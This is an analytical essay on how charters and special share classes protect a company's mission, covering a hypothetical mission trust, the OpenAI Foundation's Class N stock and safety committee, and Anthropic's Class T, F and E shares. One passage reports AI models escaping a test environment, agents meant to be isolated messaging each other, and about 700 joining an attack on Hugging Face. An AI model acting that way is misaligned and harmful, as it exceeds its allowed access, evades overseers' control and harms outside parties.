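The trust could still challenge the fairness of the move, but the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) made this harder. TripAdvisor's board had decided to move the company to Nevada after hearing that stockholders there find it harder to sue directors and controllers. A stockholder with more than half the votes approved the move, while minority stockholders overwhelmingly opposed it, according to Morris James. The court unanimously applied the business judgement rule. Entire fairness review applies only if the controller gets a material benefit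 that other stockholders do not share, and protection from purely hypothetical lawsuits is not material (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). The result could be different if a company moved to escape pending or threatened litigation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval*.

The trust would have a stronger case than TripAdvisor's minority stockholders, because the move would immediately give the family the power to elect all seven directors, a benefit nobody else would share. But a fairness trial is mostly about process and price, and the trust's share is worth $10.

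### Leaving the share in place but emptying it

The simplest way to overcome the hypothetical trust's board majority is to enlarge the board. The family can amend the bylaws by written consent to create nine seats, which would leave the trust's four directors in a minority. Even if the charter fixed the number at seven, the company could argue under *Dickey Clay* that an amendment raising it to nine would need no class vote, since the share would still elect four directors.

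Juniper's charter dealt with board expansion by giving the junior investors a class vote on any increase in the number of directors. The New York Times Company's charter instead gives its special class a proportion of the board. A third solution is to give the trust's directors extra votes under section 141(d), so that together they always have one more vote than all the other directors combined.

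If the company is a PBC, it could also drop that status. Delaware required a two-thirds vote for this until 2020, but an ordinary charter amendment is now enough. The trust would probably have no class vote on the amendment, because the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit applies to the whole company and is not specific to the mission share, much as the right to sue officers was not specific to Class A stock at Fox and Snap. The trust would still elect four directors, but they would no longer be legally free to put the mission ahead of long-term profit.

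The company could also bypass the special class by selling the business. A sale of all or substantially all of its assets needs approval from the board and a majority of the voting stock. After the sale, the trust would still elect most of the board, but the company would hold cash instead of the business. Juniper's charter gave the junior investors a class vote on such sales. That vote would not cover a publishing group's sale of its one famous newspaper if the newspaper was only a fifth of the business and the group kept its profitable printing plants. The charter should therefore name any asset that matters to the mission and require a class vote to sell it.

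Moving work into a subsidiary can also weaken the trust's control, even if no one intends that at first. While the company owns all of the subsidiary, the trust's directors control it indirectly. But if the subsidiary has 100 shares and sells 101 new ones to outside investors, the parent's stake falls to 49.8%, and the outsiders can elect the subsidiary's board. If managers have put every new project there for five years, the mission share then covers only the older projects. The three general directors and one trust director who sides with them could approve each step as a routine financing. To prevent this, the trust's rights must cover subsidiaries too, especially any sale of their shares to outsiders.

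Special-class rights are hardest to protect in insolvency. A bankruptcy court can confirm a reorganisation plan that rewrites the charter, and Delaware law lets the plan take effect without further votes by directors or stockholders. Creditors often become the company's new owners, and they have no obligation to recreate the special class.

A trust can come under this pressure long before bankruptcy. Juniper expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard by July 31, 2002, and warned that liquidation would probably follow, which would have left the junior investors with almost nothing. CIBC had obtained the power to waive many of those investors' votes when it invested the previous year. A rescuer can ask a mission trust for the same power. If the trust refuses, the company may fail and leave the trust's rights useless, so limits on debt and a healthy cash reserve probably protect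 the trust better than a veto over bankruptcy.

### The routes and the wording that closes them

The table assumes the mission share elects four of seven directors and has no general votes. "Board" means that at least one of the trust's four directors must vote with the three directors the trust does not elect.

| Route | Who can start it | Default protection | Charter wording that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
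| Amend the share's rights | Board, then general stockholders | Class vote | Repeat the class vote in the charter |
| Issue more mission shares | Board, then general stockholders | Class vote, unless the charter waives it | The class has one share, and only the trust can approve more |
| Merger or new parent company | Board, then general stockholders | Board majority only | Class vote on any change "by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise", and an equivalent share in any new parent |
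| Issue more general stock | Board | The share still elects four directors | None needed |
| Move to another state | Board, then general stockholders | Board majority; for older companies, any merger veto also applies | Class vote on any conversion or change of state |
| Drop PBC status | Board, then general stockholders | Board majority only | Class vote on any change to PBC status or the stated public benefit |
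| Enlarge the board, or raise the vote it needs | General stockholders alone | None, except a lawsuit | The trust's directors always hold a majority of board votes, and a simple majority decides |
| Sell the business | Board, then general stockholders | Board majority only | Class vote on large sales and on named assets |
| Shift work to a subsidiary | Board, or managers in small steps | Board majority only | All vetoes cover subsidiaries and sales of their shares |
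| Insolvency | Board or creditors | Board majority, but only against a voluntary filing | Class vote on large debts; no wording binds a bankruptcy court |

### A right that nobody can correct

A charter with all of this wording could be too rigid. Under section 242(b)(4), if a charter requires a larger vote for some action than the statute does, changing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Suppose the drafters protect the trust by requiring both the trust and 90% of all general shares to approve any change. If only 85% of the shares vote, even a unanimous result fails. The company could not correct a mistake in the number of directors, even if the trust, the family and every voter wanted to. The old version of section 266 required unanimity for 23 years, and no company with widely held stock could make practical use of it.

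Requiring the trust's approval in addition to the ordinary board and stockholder votes is usually enough protection. Also requiring a supermajority vote guards against a captured trust, but it makes good-faith corrections harder.

A one-share class can also lose its holder. If the trust holding the share dissolved without a successor, nobody could approve an amendment on the class's behalf, and nobody could replace the class's four directors when their terms ended. The charter should name a successor, and let an outside body or a court choose one if the named successor no longer exists.

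## The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, Altman was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The nonprofit has since given up direct control of the business in exchange for a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director.

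### Why a clear legal right failed in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board managed that subsidiary directly. The nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the subsidiary's equity, but its control didn't depend on its stake, and employees and investors had no vote on whether Sam Altman stayed as CEO.

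The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay without him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and most of the staff threatened to follow him unless the directors resigned. Other investors were considering suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee.

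If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees. The same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

An independent review later found that the board had fired Sam Altman because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns, so the crisis was not simply a contest between mission and profit. Directors might have kept more of the staff's support if they had published evidence of a danger. But employees could still threaten to resign if the board halted a valuable product, and the later restructuring does not prevent that.

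### From managing the business to choosing its directors

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that gave money to health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had the power to challenge this plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's veto rights were then being litigated in the Delaware courts.

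In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but the company had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says Jennings and Bonta prompted this change of plan.

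OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a hostile takeover. According to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain cites, in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. A share with the right to appoint every director protects the sitting directors from a hostile buyer as much as it protects the mission.

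The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Mission comes before profit | On every decision | On none | On safety and security only |
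| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% at the closing, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's warrant will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year on average. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's stock was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

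If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by $1 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $260 million. Even an unselfish director might hesitate to support the delay, because the Foundation could have spent that money on curing diseases. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might benefit from caution.

### The rights of the Class N stock

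The Foundation's power comes from its Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group for as long as it holds this stock. It can also remove them. The right has no end date, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give it up. (Companies choose their own class letters, so at Anthropic or elsewhere "Class N" could mean stock with no vote at all.)

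Enlarging OpenAI Group's board would not weaken the Foundation's control, since it would appoint the extra directors too.

The other shareholders can't appoint anyone, but they can dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain reads the company's charter as allowing a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove a director, although the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Suppose every share has one vote, the threshold counts all shares, and the Foundation votes a fraction f of them against a removal. The fraction of the remaining shares needed to remove the director is then

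(2/3) / (1 − f).

With the Foundation's original 26% stake, this comes to 90%. It would fall to 83% if new share issues reduced the stake to 20%, and to 74% if they reduced it to 10%. Microsoft's support was necessary at the start because the employees and other investors together held only 47%.

If shareholders managed to remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. *Not For Private Gain* argues that investors could still use the removal power to punish directors who put the mission first. That risk is small while the Foundation has a quarter of the stock, but it would grow if the Foundation's stake were diluted.

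The Foundation also has a set of vetoes. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the mission stated in the charter, or the company's governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects Class N.

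The last veto applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which avoids the drafting mistake that lost Juniper's investors their class vote, but it may not cover a change that hurts every class equally. The memorandum's list also omits sales of new shares in a subsidiary to outsiders. Such a sale by the subsidiary could move valuable work outside the Foundation's control unless the full documents address it.

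### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Directors of a PBC normally balance the mission against stockholders' returns, but on safety and security OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. In the earlier example of an AI company deciding whether to delay a model for six months, the directors would have to ignore the $150 million in lost profit. They could still release the model to help patients and businesses, because the mission is to benefit humanity, which includes more than safety.

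| Subject | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Remains a committee of the Foundation's board, and can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The committee's chair | Does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information |
| Shared directors | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the Foundation's board; directors on both boards have yearly training on their separate duties |
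| Independent directors | Form a majority of OpenAI Group's board, which judges their independence itself |
| Resources | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models without charge |
| Reporting | OpenAI Group publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, Altman or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's power to stop a release is therefore a real check on the chief executive, but outsiders can't tell how far it extends, because the contract that gives the committee its approval right and the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority are not public. OpenAI also has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly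 covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum does not say whether giving up the Class N stock would require notice, though California could reasonably call that a change of control. Delaware separately gets notice of significant governance changes.

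Notice gives the attorneys general time to go to court, though it doesn't give them a veto. Because they supervise the nonprofit, they can also challenge its directors for failing to remove people who undermine the mission. Jennings has said that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". At Ben & Jerry's, a federal judge held that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, two public officials can act to protect the mission, and they don't lose money when the company turns down a profitable deal.

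But those officials have other interests. The California memorandum begins with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters in the state. An elected attorney general may not want a fight with a large local employer. The Foundation does have to pay for outside experts when California reviews a change that requires notice, so lack of money should not be the obstacle.

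### The same directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also made up the entire board of OpenAI Group. The eighth was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps decide whether the directors who supervise him should keep their seats.

Critics object that a board cannot effectively supervise itself. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's and the company's boards are virtually identical and their members largely defer to Altman. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who specialises in nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, Class N shares would chiefly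 protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since two separate boards could give managers contradictory instructions, and a Foundation director with no direct view of the business might misjudge it badly. Shared directors also avoid the dispute over what a director may tell the shareholder that elected them, which has divided Delaware lawyers since the Morgans Hotel case.

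But the Foundation can be well informed without sharing nearly all its directors with OpenAI Group. Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the directors' papers. More Foundation directors could do the same.

In July 2026, David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI features both companies as customers on its website. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee, but he has only an observer's seat at OpenAI Group. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated advanced models for the US government.

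Christiano's appointment came about a month before the deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It meets the condition as Delaware describes it, which requires two such directors, including Kolter. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, and OpenAI had also described the change as an existing director leaving the company's board. If California meant that, a new appointment would not be enough, though an outside specialist in AI risk probably helps the committee more than an existing director would.

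Unless anyone has left, the Foundation now has 11 directors, and nine of them make up the whole board of OpenAI Group. If those nine approved a risky plan by seven votes to two, the Foundation's board could then consider replacing the directors who supported it. But if nobody changed their mind, the supporters would win again by seven to four, even with the other two Foundation directors, Kolter and Christiano, against them. Those two could change the result only if the nine had split five to four.

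The overlap between the boards matters less on safety decisions. On these, directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission in either role, so their legal duties do not conflict, although their business interests may. The committee can also act without the full board's approval, which gives Kolter and Christiano more influence over safety. On prices, acquisitions or political lobbying, directors on both boards must weigh stockholders' returns when acting for the company but serve only the mission when acting for the Foundation.

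### How the Foundation used its powers in 2026

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence came out in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted.

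This answers part of Weissman's objection, because the committee has at least slowed some releases. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so his testimony doesn't show whether the committee has ever won a serious disagreement with management.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That fairly describes who does the research, but it leaves out the nonprofit's power to halt the company's models.

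An incident in July raised the question of what the committee knew. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required", and testing resumed on July 7, three days after the agents crashed an internal server.

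Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public record of whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. These models did harm during testing, before any decision to release them, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. The committee's broader authority over safety practices could have, but only if its part-time members had known what was happening. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public sign that it had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

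OpenAI could list on the stock market in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would probably make OpenAI a "controlled company", exempt from the exchange's rules on independent directors, but its promises to the attorneys general would still require an independent majority.

A listing could make the Foundation's directors harder to remove. If the Foundation still had 26% of the votes and holders of only 85% of the other shares voted, a unanimous vote by those holders would reach only 63% of the total, short of the two-thirds needed to remove a director. But selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and bring in investors who might press it to accept weaker rights.

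Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the company goes public. The company cannot take away the Class N powers without the Foundation's approval, and California would have at least 21 days to object. But most of the people who would decide for the Foundation are also the directors preparing to take the company public.

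## Anthropic's Class T, Class F and Class E shares

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020. In 2023 Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose some of its directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors. At the listing, the founders also received a special share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

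### From one director to four

Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust alone. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, says the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said this would let the trust ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market".

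The board later grew to seven seats. The charter has let the trust elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust first had four directors in place that April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps.

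*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force, reports that Kreps resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For more than four months, then, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not used it, and Amodei would have decided any question that split the two groups. The trust could have ended this at any time by appointing another director.

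In its S-1, the registration document for the listing, Anthropic promises that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. The trust should therefore keep its majority if the board grows. But "authorized members" includes empty seats, so the promise doesn't protect the trust's majority among sitting directors when a seat is vacant.

The listing changed who elects the other three.

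| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | 4 |
| Holders of common stock | 2 | None separately |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | 1 | None separately |
| The founders' special share and the public's shares, voting together | None | 3 |

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held the two common seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred investors' seat. Because the founders' share has a majority of the new combined vote, the founders now control all three seats, and outside investors can no longer fill one by themselves.

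*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted to help protect its founders from outside shareholders' pressure. The following month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the supervoting plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It had to settle the matter before listing because American exchanges bar a listed company from creating a class of shares with more votes than any existing class.

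Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed two days later with a final total of 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five classes of common stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
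| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors, with no general vote | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only "certain limited matters" | No |

The general vote covers the three remaining board seats, shareholder proposals and other matters that go to stockholders as a whole. Anthropic calls the structure "novel".

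Class N keeps Anthropic's largest business partners out of the general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Microsoft started with about 27% of OpenAI, close to Amazon and Google's combined stake in Anthropic, but unlike them it can use its stake to help remove directors. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of Class N in a private sale alongside the public offering.

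A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction applies to the partner but not to the buyer. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of all the stock. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and also have no general vote.

Class A holders get one vote each, but Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. They might hold the deciding votes only when the founders cannot agree or after the founders' share has ended.

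### Why new shares cannot dilute Class F

A supervoting share at Google or Meta has ten votes however many other shares exist, so its weight falls as the company issues ordinary stock. Class F has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have N votes between them, the number F that gives Class F 50.1% of the total is

F / (F + N) = 0.501, which means F = (0.501 / 0.499) × N ≈ 1.004N.

Class F casts about 10.04 billion votes when Class A has 10 billion. If Amazon and Google sold 4 billion Class N shares to the public, those shares would become Class A shares, raising Class A to 14 billion votes and Class F to about 14.06 billion. Google's founders had to create a new class of non-voting stock and go through a lawsuit with their shareholders to get most of this protection. Anthropic's founders have it from the first day of trading, and it also applies when they sell or give away their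 own shares.

The percentage applies to all outstanding votes, so Class F's share of the votes cast is higher when some other shareholders don't vote. If holders of 85% of the Class A shares voted, Class F would have 54% of the votes cast at the meeting.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If they held ordinary supervoting stock, keeping that pledge would reduce their voting power. Suppose the seven founders own 1.68 billion of 10 billion Class A shares, or 240 million each.

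| | If founders' shares had ten votes each | With Class F |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes before their gifts | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| Founders' votes after giving away 80% | 25.8% | 51.8% |

The first column assumes that shares lose their extra votes when a founder gives them away, as Google's do when a founder sells. The second column adds the founders' own Class A votes to the 50.1%.

Founders can therefore give away most of their shares and stay in control, as Mark Zuckerberg also wanted to do when Facebook proposed non-voting shares in 2016. But after the gifts they will bear less of any loss they cause. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, the seven founders together own about 10% of it now and would own about 2% after their gifts. Lichtenberg reports that each can keep a say over Class F even after giving away 98%. A founder at that limit would still have about $400 million of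 stock at the offer price, but if all seven reached it, together they would own only about 0.2% of Anthropic. Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes would then apply in full to the general vote, but less to how the company is run, as long as the trust's four directors were willing to use their majority.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They own Class F through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to vote the shares (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report). Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote.

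If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose Class A holders vote 6 billion to 4 billion in favour of a proposal. Class F would add about 6.02 billion votes in favour and 4.02 billion against, and the proposal would pass with 60%, the same as without Class F. The Founders Share at Reuters multiplies other shareholders' votes in a similar way, but the trustees there use it to defeat a hostile buyer.

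When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has a majority. If one founder leaves, deadlock becomes more likely because the remaining six can split three to three. A founder who wanted to let the public decide could then create a tie by siding with the minority.

A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Two members would be a majority of three, so two people could eventually direct more than half of the general vote. According to Ya Libnan, the count covers co-founders "or their successors". If successors can replace departed founders, Class F could continue after all the founders whose judgement justified it have left.

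KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the board will next divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. With seven directors, the groups would have two or three members. Outside investors would control the general vote for the first time, but they would need up to three years to replace the three directors it elects. They would still have no say over the trust's four directors.

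The staggered terms could also slow the trust down. Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders need cause to remove a director with a staggered term. Anthropic says the trust can generally remove its own directors. That power will matter more after Class F ends, because the trust could otherwise have to wait three years for an election.

### How the trustees are chosen and what they may decide

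The trust has five places for trustees. At the listing one was vacant, and four people held the rest:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government adviser, who joined in October.

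Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, according to Zinner. Neither the founders nor the investors vote on trustees, so a buyer cannot replace them by acquiring shares. But nobody outside the trust can correct a bad choice, and a one-year term gives a dissenting trustee little security, since three of the four current trustees could presumably decline to renew the fourth's appointment. By comparison, removing a trustee from the New York Times family's trust takes six votes out of eight.

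The trustees must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee, so she learns about the appointment before it takes effect. Nasdaq normally requires all the committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL points out that Anthropic can use the exemption for controlled companies. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block an appointment, but it gives the company time to object in private.

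Two of the five founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined (Anthropic). Cuéllar was no longer named as a trustee by October 2026. Half of the trustees at the listing had served less than six months, and they share responsibility for overseeing people who have worked together for most of a decade.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise but do not approve models. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release directly.

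loops found that the charter before the listing required advance notice to the trust of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The purpose is presumably to let the trust act through its directors before it is too late. If Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, for example, the trustees could ask their four directors to vote against it. They could not order them to, since directors must use their own judgement, but they could replace a director who seemed likely to ignore the danger. This works only if the notice arrives early enough to find a replacement, and the trust took months to look for one in 2026.

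The trust's power to elect four directors is also weaker if someone else must approve one of them, and Zinner reports that the final prospectus adds such a requirement. If the founders or the existing board have that approval right, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. The approver could not impose its own candidate, but it could hold out for someone acceptable or leave the seat empty. An empty seat would bring back the three-to-three board of the summer of 2026. The requirement could matter more than any other feature of Class T, depending almost entirely on who must approve and on what grounds they may refuse.

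### Who can amend or end Class T

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's early description of "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise over time because, according to the lawyers who described the trust in 2023, Anthropic would gain experience with the arrangement and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

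In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published, and that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and found the voting thresholds for changing the trust. It found nothing worse in the charter and called this "a small positive update," but kept its main concerns.

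The September 2026 charter seems to have been stronger. loops found no term in it that let other stockholders override the trust. The company could convert Class T into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic then listed its shares and adopted another new charter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust keeps its majority only as long as at least one of those two groups wants it to.

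The S-1's cover says Class E gives employees a vote on "certain limited matters" but doesn't list them, which is consistent with that reading but does not establish it. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. Changes to the trust are an obvious candidate, because it is hard to see why Anthropic would give employees voting shares with no economic rights unless it wanted their agreement to something important. But neither description mentions overruling the trust or gives a voting threshold, so the claim rests for now on Mowshowitz's reading.

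Delaware law limits how such a power could work. The founders and employees could not amend the charter on their own, because an amendment first needs the board's approval, and the trust elects most of the board. Section 242(b)(2) would also give Class T its own vote on any change that harmed its special rights. The two groups would therefore need a mechanism that already exists to overrule an unwilling trust.

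| Possible mechanism | What the founders and employees would have to do | Could the trust stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the charter that ends or changes Class T after a specified vote | Win the vote | No, because the change would follow the share's own terms |
| A term in the trust agreement that lets them dissolve the trust or replace trustees | Meet the agreement's conditions | Only if the agreement lets it |
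| An ordinary charter amendment | Win over at least one trust-elected director, then the Class T vote | Yes |
| A merger that cancels Class T | Win over at least one trust-elected director | Perhaps, by replacing the director in time or through a class vote on mergers |

The last two rows assume that all seven seats are full. Mowshowitz's reading would require something like the first or second row.

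The S-1 also covers the possibility that the trust will no longer hold Class T. According to KSL, Anthropic says its arrangements "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not committed to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a fairly weak fallback, because PBC directors have wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against profit, and the new holder would choose four of them.

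If Mowshowitz is right, the failsafe power to overrule the trust has moved since 2023 from stockholders, including investors who might want a higher profit or a sale, to people who work at Anthropic or founded it. An outside buyer would find it harder to dismantle the trust by offering investors a high price. But because the founders are also senior executives, the change would make it easier for the managers whom the trust is supposed to check to dismantle it.

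The employees' role could protect the trust or weaken it. If both groups must agree, employees, many of whom joined because of the mission, could refuse to help founders who wanted to abandon it. But employees also report to the founders, and they often own ordinary shares whose value might fall if the trust's directors stopped a product. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who had no vote reversed a decision by the nonprofit's board by threatening to leave. Class E would give Anthropic's employees a formal and less public way to do something similar.

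Without the employees, the founders can still use their 50.1% to block any merger or charter amendment that needs a general stockholder vote. Unless the charter prevents it, they could also change the bylaws, as the Redstone family did at CBS, so that four directors are no longer enough to approve a decision.

### Founders as stewards

Ya Libnan quotes Anthropic's claim that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company supports this by citing revenue it has given up. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cybersecurity, and chose not to build image or video generators, so it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also warns investors that such decisions may hurt the share price.

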